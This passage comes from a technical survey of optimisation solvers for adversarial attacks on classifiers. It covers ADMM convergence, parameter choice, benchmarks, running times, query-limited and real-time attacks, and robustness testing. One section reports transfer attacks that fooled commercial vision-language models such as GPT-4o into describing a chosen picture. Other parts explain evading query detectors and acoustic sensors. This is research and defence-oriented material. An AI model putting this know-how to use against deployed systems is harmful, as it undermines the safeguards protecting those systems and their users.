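These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an attack that breaks them may still converge. Without smoothness, however, ADMM can fail to converge. Wang and colleagues minimise −|x| + |y| subject to x = y, with x between −1 and 1. Every allowed point is optimal because the objective is always zero there. Yet from one starting point, ADMM alternates x between 2/ρ and −2/ρ while y stays at 0. A larger ρ narrows the gap between x and y but does not close it.

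The same thing can happen in an attack. Consider a single pixel at 0.5 and a network with two ReLUs whose margin is

0.3 − max(0, δ) − max(0, −δ).

The margin is 0.3 − |δ|, so the smallest adversarial perturbations are 0.3 and −0.3. At these values the two labels tie, and any larger change makes the margin negative. Suppose size is measured by δ² and the loss weight c is 2. With ρ = 3, the network's copy of δ moves to 0.3 in the first iteration. The other copy then goes to 0.36, 0.324 and 0.310, and converges to 0.3.

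With ρ = 1, the size step moves its copy back so far that the other side of the boundary becomes nearer, and the network's copy jumps to −0.3. The same then happens in the opposite direction, so the network's copy alternates indefinitely between 0.3 and −0.3, and the other copy settles into a cycle between 0.18 and −0.18. Any ρ above 2 avoids this, although no finite L exists for this network and neither theorem applies.

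An attacker loses nothing in this case, because the network's copy is at a smallest perturbation in every iteration. A forward pass through the network shows that the candidate works, whether or not the algorithm has converged. This helps explain why ADMM attacks succeed so often without a convergence proof, including the near-perfect success rates of Zhao and colleagues in 2018. However, a forward pass cannot show that no smaller adversarial perturbation exists. The missing theory would have provided evidence about size, but even a convergence proof would only show that the perturbation is a stationary point.

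ADMM has a similar record in other fields. Hong et al. and Wang et al. both list non-convex problems on which it works well, such as phase retrieval and matrix completion. Many of these applications came before any proof that covered them.

### Setting ρ and c

The loss weight c determines which problem the attack solves, since it sets the value of a wrong label relative to a small perturbation. The penalty parameter ρ affects how ADMM gets to the answer. On a convex problem it changes only the speed, but in the ℓ0 attack and on deep networks it can change the result as well. The 2018 attack used these values:

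| Size minimised | Dataset | c | ρ | c/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, squared | all three | searched, starting at 0.001 | 20 | varies |
| ℓ1 | MNIST | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 300 | 0.13 |
| | ImageNet | 200 | 2,000 | 0.10 |
| ℓ∞ | all three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | MNIST | 20 | searched, starting at 3 | 6.7 at first |
| | CIFAR-10 | 200 | searched, starting at 40 | 5 at first |

The linearised margin suggests why a fixed c works for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ while ℓ2 needs a search. Under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, a perturbation reduces the objective once c exceeds 1/‖∇m‖_q, where q is the dual exponent. This threshold does not depend on how far the image is from the boundary, so a single large value of c can work for many images. In the two-entry example, the threshold is 1/3 for ℓ1 and 1/4 for ℓ∞.

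For the squared ℓ2 size, the threshold is 2m(x0)/‖∇m‖₂², which is 0.12 in the example and doubles if the margin doubles. An image far from the boundary therefore needs a larger c than one close to it, and no single value is best for both.

The thresholds also explain the different scales in the table. With c = 2, the ℓ1 attack can work only if the margin's slope at some entry is steeper than 0.5, while a slope of 0.005 is enough with c = 200. An ImageNet photograph has hundreds of times as many entries as a digit, so each entry is likely to affect the margin less. The ℓ∞ attack depends on the sum of the absolute slopes over all entries, which only has to exceed 10 when c = 0.1.

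Each z-step depends on c and ρ only through their ratio c/ρ, because dividing the step's objective by ρ does not change where its minimum lies. On a linear stretch of the network, the step moves z by at most (c/ρ)·‖∇m‖₂. A small ratio keeps these moves small, so the method needs many iterations. A large ratio lets z reach the boundary in a single step, but z may land on a distant part of it.

If L is the smoothness constant of the unweighted loss, the threshold becomes ρ > 2cL, which suggests that an attacker who raises c to force a wrong label should raise ρ as well. The ℓ2 attack instead holds ρ at 20 while it searches over c.

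A rough calculation puts the ρ used in practice far below the range where convergence is proven. *SuperDeepFool* reports that the largest curvature of a standard CIFAR-10 network is on average 74 times the length of its gradient. If the gradient of the margin had length 1, the ℓ1 attack with c = 40 would need ρ to be at least 2 × 40 × 74 = 5,920, but it used 300. A different network could have a different curvature, but a longer gradient would raise the required ρ. At ρ = 5,920, each ℓ1 size step would remove only 0.00017 from each change, so guaranteeing convergence might make the attack very slow.

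Under ℓ0, a larger ρ brings more successes but also more changed entries. The ℓ0 penalty counts changed entries, so a successful attack that needs to change k entries lowers the objective only if c·m(x0) is greater than k. With c = 20 and a margin of m(x0) = 1, for instance, the attack must change fewer than 20 entries to lower the objective.

### Solvers without a second copy

ALMA (Rony et al., 2021) also uses an augmented Lagrangian, but it applies the multiplier to the misclassification constraint and makes no copy of the image. Its multiplier is a single number μ, whereas ADMM's dual variable has one entry per pixel value. This μ takes the place of the loss weight c, and the attack adjusts it as it runs.

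In the two-entry example under squared ℓ2, a basic version of this method with ρ = 1 minimises

‖δ‖₂² + μm + m²/2

and then adds the remaining margin m to μ. Starting from zero, μ goes to 0.1, 0.117 and 0.119, and converges to 0.12, the threshold that the ADMM attack has to search for. On a deep network, ALMA takes one gradient step between updates of μ instead of minimising exactly.

Wang and colleagues argue that ADMM may be a better choice than the augmented Lagrangian method for some non-convex, non-smooth problems. Their example minimises x² − y² subject to x = y, with x between −1 and 1. The augmented Lagrangian method minimises over x and y together, which makes x jump between −1 and 1, while ADMM converges for any fixed ρ above 4. This result does not count against ALMA, because the example's constraint joins two copies of a variable and ALMA has only one.

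The proximal-splitting attack extends ALMA to segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Each pixel's label gives a constraint with its own multiplier, and a proximal step handles the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. The attack uses splitting but, unlike ADMM, it doesn't keep a running record of the disagreement between copies of a variable.

The boundary attack that Brendel and colleagues published in 2019 starts from an image that the network already mislabels and moves along the decision boundary towards x0. At each point it linearises the margin and chooses a step d by solving a small problem:

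minimise ‖δ + d‖_p

subject to: the linearised margin at δ + d is zero,

‖d‖₂ ≤ r, and the new image stays in the box.

The second line of constraints includes a trust region, a ball of radius r within which the attack relies on the linear approximation. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack also projects onto a linearised boundary inside the box, but it averages two projections, rather than using a trust region, to limit the effect of poor approximations. Brendel and colleagues' small problem is convex for p = 1, 2 or ∞ and, like the size step in ADMM, needs no calls to the network.

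PyGRANSO is a general solver for constrained problems with functions that are not differentiable everywhere. Liang and colleagues applied it to adversarial attacks in 2023. The attacker supplies the perturbation size and the constraints as functions, without deriving a proximal step or projection for each new measure of size. The solver estimates curvature from past gradients and solves a quadratic problem to find each step. It also measures how far its final point is from being stationary and from satisfying the constraints, which provides a better stopping rule than a fixed number of iterations. A full curvature matrix would have about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 72 billion for an ImageNet image, so large images need an approximation that uses less memory.

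For the ℓ0 count, the 2024 attack σ-zero minimises a smooth substitute,

Σ δ_i²/(δ_i² + σ),

together with the classification loss. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. After each gradient step, σ-zero cancels the changes below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the image is adversarial and lowers it when the image is not. The ℓ0 ADMM attack also cancels small changes, but its threshold of √(2/ρ) stays fixed throughout a run, so it has to start again with another ρ. ATOS uses a similar smooth count.

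### Unequal budgets and AttackBench

Developers usually test a new attack with their own settings, which makes published comparisons unreliable. *AttackBench* (2024) criticises the field for using different experimental set-ups, hyperparameters and numbers of forward and backward passes, and argues that this can unfairly favour one attack over another. The 2018 ADMM tests illustrate the problem. Their settings allow the following number of gradient evaluations for one image and one target:

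| ADMM attack | Calculation | Maximum gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 10 iterations × 9 values of c × 1,000 Adam steps | 90,000 |
| ℓ0 | 9 values of ρ × 10 iterations × 1,000 Adam steps | 90,000 |
| ℓ1 | 80 iterations × 2,000 Adam steps | 160,000 |
| ℓ∞ | 100 iterations × 2,000 Adam steps | 200,000 |

The main competing method in the ℓ∞ test took ten gradient steps for each perturbation budget. Even if it had tried 100 budgets, it would have used only 1,000 gradient evaluations, so ADMM's smaller perturbations could be largely due to its extra computation. We cannot tell from the 2018 results whether splitting beats a single-copy solver given the same number of gradient evaluations.

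AttackBench compares more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Very few outperform all the others. The benchmark also revealed implementation faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or running at all. A poor result for a published attack may therefore be due as much to its code as to its mathematics. Such faults could also explain some of the conflicting results for StrAttack and the homotopy attack.

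An indirect comparison suggests that the ℓ2 ADMM attack would perform worse than later methods. In the 2018 ImageNet tests, its perturbations were on average 17% smaller than Carlini and Wagner's for random targets and 19% smaller for the hardest targets. In the *SuperDeepFool* paper's tests, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack's median perturbation was half the size of Carlini and Wagner's, and the attack used about 1% as many gradient evaluations. The ADMM tests were targeted and used a different network, so these percentages are not directly comparable. Still, ADMM reduced the average perturbation size by at most a fifth and used up to 90,000 evaluations, which is weak evidence that it would compete with attacks that need only about 1,000.

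## What solver speed changes for classifiers in use

An attacker may have days to prepare a perturbation or only a hundredth of a second, so a solver that is fast enough in one setting can be too slow in another. Judging which settings a solver suits requires converting gradient counts into running times.

### From gradient evaluations to seconds

Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, timed several attacks on ResNet-34 using one A30 graphics card. Each attack ran for ten iterations on batches of 50 ImageNet photographs. The researchers also tested whether the perturbed images fooled Inception v3, which the attacks had not used.

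| Attack | Time | Success on ResNet-34 | Success on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.3 s | 98.7% | 20.5% |
| Iterated fast gradient | 20.7 s | 99.6% | 20.6% |
| The same with momentum | 20.9 s | 100% | 36.8% |
| AdaMI | 23.8 s | 100% | 38.4% |
| NCS | 288.4 s | 100% | 62.8% |

AdaMI, the paper's own method, replaces the sign function in the momentum attack with a separate scale for each pixel value, based on past steps. NCS is an earlier momentum-based attack that transfers well to other networks.

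The paper doesn't state how many images each time covers. It is probably the whole test set of 1,000, since 21 seconds for a single batch would be very slow on this card. PGD then made 10,000 gradient evaluations at about 2.1 milliseconds each. At that rate, the 2018 settings of Zhao and colleagues give the following estimates for one image and one target:

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Estimated time |
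|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 10 | 0.02 s |
| Linearised ADMM, if it runs 1,000 iterations | 1,000 | 2 s |
| ADMM, ℓ2 | up to 90,000 | 3.2 minutes |
| ADMM, ℓ1 | up to 160,000 | 5.7 minutes |
| ADMM, ℓ∞ | up to 200,000 | 7.1 minutes |

Zhao and colleagues used an older card and, for ImageNet, larger images, so their own runs probably took longer.

The number of outer iterations doesn't predict these running times well. The ℓ2 ADMM attack and PGD both run for ten iterations here, but each ADMM iteration can require 9,000 gradient evaluations. NCS also runs for ten iterations but takes 13.5 times as long as PGD, presumably because it computes many more gradients in each. An attack can also take a long time even when each iteration needs little computation, as StrAttack does on ImageNet.

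The average time per image can also be much shorter than the wait for results. At the estimated rate, one step on a batch of 50 takes about 0.11 seconds. The ℓ2 ADMM attack may need 90,000 steps in a row, so all 50 results would arrive together after about 2.7 hours, although the average is 3.2 minutes per image. Smaller batches would shorten the wait, but extra graphics cards can't run the steps for one image at the same time because each step depends on the one before it. The average is therefore more relevant to an attacker with a large collection of images than to one with a deadline, who needs to know the wait.

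### Perturbations prepared in advance

If the attacker has the inputs beforehand, a slow solver mainly limits how many they can attack. At the estimated rate, the 900 targeted attacks in the 2018 ImageNet tests would take two days under ℓ2 and more than four under ℓ∞. Attacking all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, with one target each, would take 111 days with the ℓ2 attack and about 18 minutes with ten-step PGD.

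An attacker who needs only a handful of images can spend minutes on each, so speed matters less than what the extra time achieves. In Tao and colleagues' tests, it achieved almost nothing on ResNet-34 itself, where PGD already fooled the network on 98.7% of the photographs. On Inception v3, NCS took an extra quarter of a second per image and tripled PGD's success rate, but its images differed more from the originals, scoring 61 on a measure of visual difference where PGD's scored 13.

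### Solving the physics once

Sometimes the network accounts for little of the computation in an attack. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024) considers a submarine that wants to pass an underwater microphone undetected. A neural network classifies the spectrogram of the received sound, a picture of how its frequencies change over time. A second source, the interferer, emits a sound intended to make the network miss the submarine. The attacker controls only what the interferer emits, and that sound must travel through the water before it reaches the microphone.

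The wave equation describes how the signal travels through the water. To solve it on a computer, Bassett and colleagues divide the water into a mesh and time into short steps. A mesh of 10,000 points over 1,000 time steps, for example, gives the problem ten million pressure variables, although the attacker chooses only the 1,000 values of the emitted signal. The objective is the network's loss, and a further constraint limits the signal to frequencies that a real loudspeaker can produce.

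A straightforward solver would simulate the whole body of water every time it tried a new signal. Let q be the sources of sound, A the matrix of the discretised wave equation and D the matrix that picks out the pressure at the microphone. The microphone then receives

DᵀA⁻¹q.

Computing A⁻¹q first takes a new simulation for every q. Bassett and colleagues instead compute DᵀA⁻¹ first and store it, since it does not depend on q. The water responds to a pulse in the same way whenever the pulse occurs, so a single calculation, which takes about as long as one simulation, covers every moment at which the microphone records.

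The stored matrix saves more simulations as the number of steps grows. The usual method needs two simulations for each gradient, one forwards and one backwards, so 1,000 gradient evaluations would take 2,000 simulations. With the stored matrix, each evaluation needs only multiplications and a pass through the network. The same matrix also works for other routes of the submarine or the interferer, because their positions enter through q, but a new microphone position would require a new matrix.

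Bassett and colleagues report that this made their computations much faster. They used an ordinary gradient method with a projection onto the allowed frequencies, and did not need a better optimiser. Splitting methods such as ADMM can similarly separate a slow step from a fast one, but ADMM has to repeat the slow step in every iteration. In Bassett and colleagues' problem, the slow part is linear and fixed, so they only need to solve it once.

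The calculation is still done in advance, not live. It treats the submarine's own sound as known for the whole period and assumes open water, where echoes from the seabed and the surface don't matter.

### When queries are the limit

An attacker who sees only a classifier's outputs needs queries as well as computation, and a faster processor would not shorten the time imposed by a query limit. At one query per second, the 16,058 queries of a targeted ZO-ADMM attack on an ImageNet photograph would take about four and a half hours. If the classifier returned only labels, the attack would need 1.52 million queries, which would take more than 17 days.

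A solver like BO-ADMM, which needs fewer queries but computes more between them, can therefore be a sensible choice if its larger perturbations are acceptable.

A service can further hinder attackers by comparing each query with recent ones. To estimate a gradient, an attacker sends a cluster of nearly identical images, 21 at a time in ZO-ADMM, then another cluster similar to the first. Few ordinary users do this, so the comparison may reveal the attack. It can also produce false alarms, since consecutive frames from a video camera are nearly identical too.

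If the operator uses such a detector to block an account after 100 similar queries, the useful figure is the share of images on which an attack succeeds within 100 queries, which an average query count does not give.

### Signals that arrive during the attack

Live speech imposes a stricter limit. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who plays noise while a person speaks to a voice-command system. The attacker must choose the noise based on what the person has already said, and can only alter the part of the command still to come. Waiting gives the attacker more information about the command but leaves less of it to perturb.

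Gong and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner's speech attack takes about an hour per recording, which is 3,600 times the length of a one-second command. Even an instantaneous version could not run while someone is speaking, because it would need the complete recording.

They therefore replace the solver with a neural network that learns to imitate it. The target recognises ten spoken commands in one-second clips, each with 16,000 sound values. The perturbation consists of five bursts of noise, each lasting 0.01 seconds, and the attacker has to choose when to play them. The method has three stages:

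1. **Solve offline.** An evolutionary search finds good times for the five bursts in each training clip. It uses the target's confidence scores and a population of 10 over 75 iterations, or about 750 calls to the target per clip. For the more than 20,000 clips, that is about 15 million calls.
2. **Imitate.** A recurrent network, which reads the sound in order, learns to predict those times from the part of the clip that it has heard so far.
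3. **Attack live.** The network updates its prediction every 0.01 seconds and plays a burst as soon as a predicted time arrives.

At the loudest setting, the offline search changed the recognised command in up to 90.5% of clips, and the live attack in up to 43.5%. The live attack, also at this setting, reached 42.2% on clips that neither the target nor the attacking network had seen in training. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the bursts are audible even when quiet, though they resemble the buzzing of ordinary loudspeakers.

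The live attack's lack of access to future audio may explain less of the gap than it seems to. The attack played its bursts an average of 0.1135 seconds away from the times the search had produced, and the average error was still 0.1091 seconds when the network received the whole clip before predicting. Most of the timing error therefore comes from the network's imperfect imitation of the search. The search is harder to imitate because it is partly random and can produce different times on different runs. But timing error is only an indirect measure of success, because a burst at a different moment may work just as well.

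The test also left out how sound weakens and distorts in the air, so the success rates are for digitally added noise. Bassett and colleagues model sound propagation but assume that the original signal is known, while Gong and colleagues predict an unknown signal but ignore propagation. A live attack in a real room would have to predict the signal and account for propagation.

The method in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (2021) also predicts a perturbation for speech that has not yet arrived. An earlier approach avoided prediction by constantly attacking a single wake word. This works in real time but does not affect whole sentences.

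### Universal perturbations and warm starts

A universal perturbation is a single δ that fools the classifier on many inputs. The attacker computes it once and adds it to each new input, so the solver's speed hardly matters. If computing δ takes a million gradient evaluations and the attacker uses it on a million inputs, the average is one evaluation per input.

A single perturbation that must work for several inputs is usually larger than one made for a single input. Suppose two inputs each have a margin of 0.6, with gradients (3, 1) and (−3, 1). Each alone needs a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.19. But lowering the first entry of δ reduces the first input's margin and increases the second's, so the smallest δ that works for both is (0, −0.6), which is more than three times as large. More inputs create more such conflicts, and there may be no single δ within a fixed size limit that works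 for all of them.

ADMM suits this problem in principle because it can give each input its own copy of δ, improve the copies separately and push them toward a common value. The separate steps can run on different machines, which shortens the preparation, but the finished perturbation takes the same time to apply whichever method produced it.

*ROOM* (2022) combines the two approaches for attacks under time limits. It finds that universal perturbations need no computation during the attack but succeed less often, while solvers that work on each input are too slow. It proposes preparing a starting point offline and letting a solver improve it once the input arrives. In the two-input example, a solver that starts from (0, −0.6) has a working perturbation immediately and can use any remaining time to make it smaller.

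A solver with an uncertain deadline should also have a usable perturbation whenever it stops. The iterated fast gradient method often does not, because it divides the budget ε by a planned number of steps. If it stops after five of ten planned steps, no pixel has changed by more than ε/2. AdaMI's steps shrink over time and do not depend on a planned total, so the attacker can stop or continue at any point. However, Tao and colleagues note that the momentum attack may do better with few iterations because its steps are larger.

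### Transfer to commercial models

A transfer attack also has no deadline, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network. Sending the finished image to the target takes only one query, so rate limits and searches for clusters of similar queries offer little protection.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, measured transfer to commercial models that describe images in words. They computed perturbations on three public image encoders and tried to make each model describe a chosen target picture instead of the original. An attack counted as successful if a language model gave the two descriptions a similarity score above 0.3 out of 1. The table shows success rates on 100 images, with limits on the largest change in brightness levels out of 255:

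| Optimiser and limit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated fast gradient, 16 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| The same with momentum, 16 | 93% | 91% | 20% |
| PGD with Adam, 16 | 95% | 86% | 28% |
| Iterated fast gradient, 8 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| Iterated fast gradient, 4 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that their approach does not depend on the optimiser. Their GPT-4o results fit that conclusion well. On Gemini 2.0, however, momentum raised success by 13 percentage points, which is probably more than chance. With momentum, success on Claude 3.5 fell by 9 points, but that could be chance with only 100 images. The limit on perturbation size had a larger and more consistent effect. Reducing it from 16 to 4 cut success on GPT-4o from 95% to 26%, so an attack that finds the smallest perturbation for the substitute would be poorly suited to this task.

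Solving the substitute problem more accurately can reduce success on the commercial models. When Li and colleagues matched whole images, they reached the greatest similarity to the target picture on the substitutes but the lowest success on the commercial models. Matching random parts of the images transferred far better. Using one substitute instead of three reduced success by about 40%. Extra computation still helped, with an increase from 100 to 300 steps improving the results on Gemini and Claude by about 10%.

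The high rates also depend on a lenient definition of success. Under the scoring instructions, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means "related but not highly similar". In a larger test of 1,000 images, the success rate on GPT-4o was 87% at a threshold of 0.3, 61% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.9. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates may not apply to their successors.

None of the three optimisers uses ADMM. Zhao and colleagues ran their 2018 attacks only on their own copies of networks, so they did not measure a success rate against a commercial service. Li and colleagues' results suggest that replacing the optimiser with ADMM would matter less than the choice of substitutes and objective, but they did not test this.

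### Testing and training with faster solvers

A fast solver is often more useful to defenders than to attackers. An attacker may need only one image that fools the classifier, while a robustness test takes hundreds or thousands of attacks and adversarial training takes millions. Defenders also have the network's gradients and can query it without limit, so computation is their main constraint.

In one hour, the card that Tao and colleagues used can perform about 1.7 million gradient evaluations. With the maximum number of evaluations per image, the ℓ2 ADMM attack would cover 18 images with one target each. If the network withstood the attack on half of them, the standard error of that proportion would be about 12 percentage points. An attack that used 1,000 evaluations per image would cover 1,690 images and reduce the standard error to 1.2 points. Ten-step PGD could cover the entire ImageNet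 validation set, which almost eliminates sampling error, but it would overestimate robustness by the share of images that only a stronger attack would fool.

That share can be large, as it was for the published defence that mostly withstood PGD but not Croce and Hein's attack. Any weakness in the solver makes the network look more robust than it is.

A badly chosen step size is one such weakness. Tao and colleagues list PGD's fixed steps and its sensitivity to settings among its known faults, and note that signed gradient steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems. Suppose an attack changes a single pixel, the loss peaks at a change of 0.25, and only changes between 0.235 and 0.265 fool the network. Signed steps of 0.1 from the original image reach 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then alternate between 0.2 and 0.3. Running more steps would not help, and the tester would wrongly record the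 image as robust. If the step size is instead 0.1/√t at step t, the attack reaches 0.237 and succeeds at the seventh step, with no extra computation.

Adversarial training runs the attack on every image in every pass through the data. With ten-step PGD, each image needs ten gradient evaluations for the attack and one to update the network, so training takes roughly 11 times as long as usual. Zhao and colleagues retrained on a fixed set of 9,000 adversarial digits. At the ℓ2 ADMM attack's maximum of 90,000 gradient evaluations per image, generating that set would take 810 million evaluations. Ten-step PGD could generate 81 million adversarial digits with that many evaluations, enough for new perturbations in each of 1,350 passes through MNIST's 60,000 training images.
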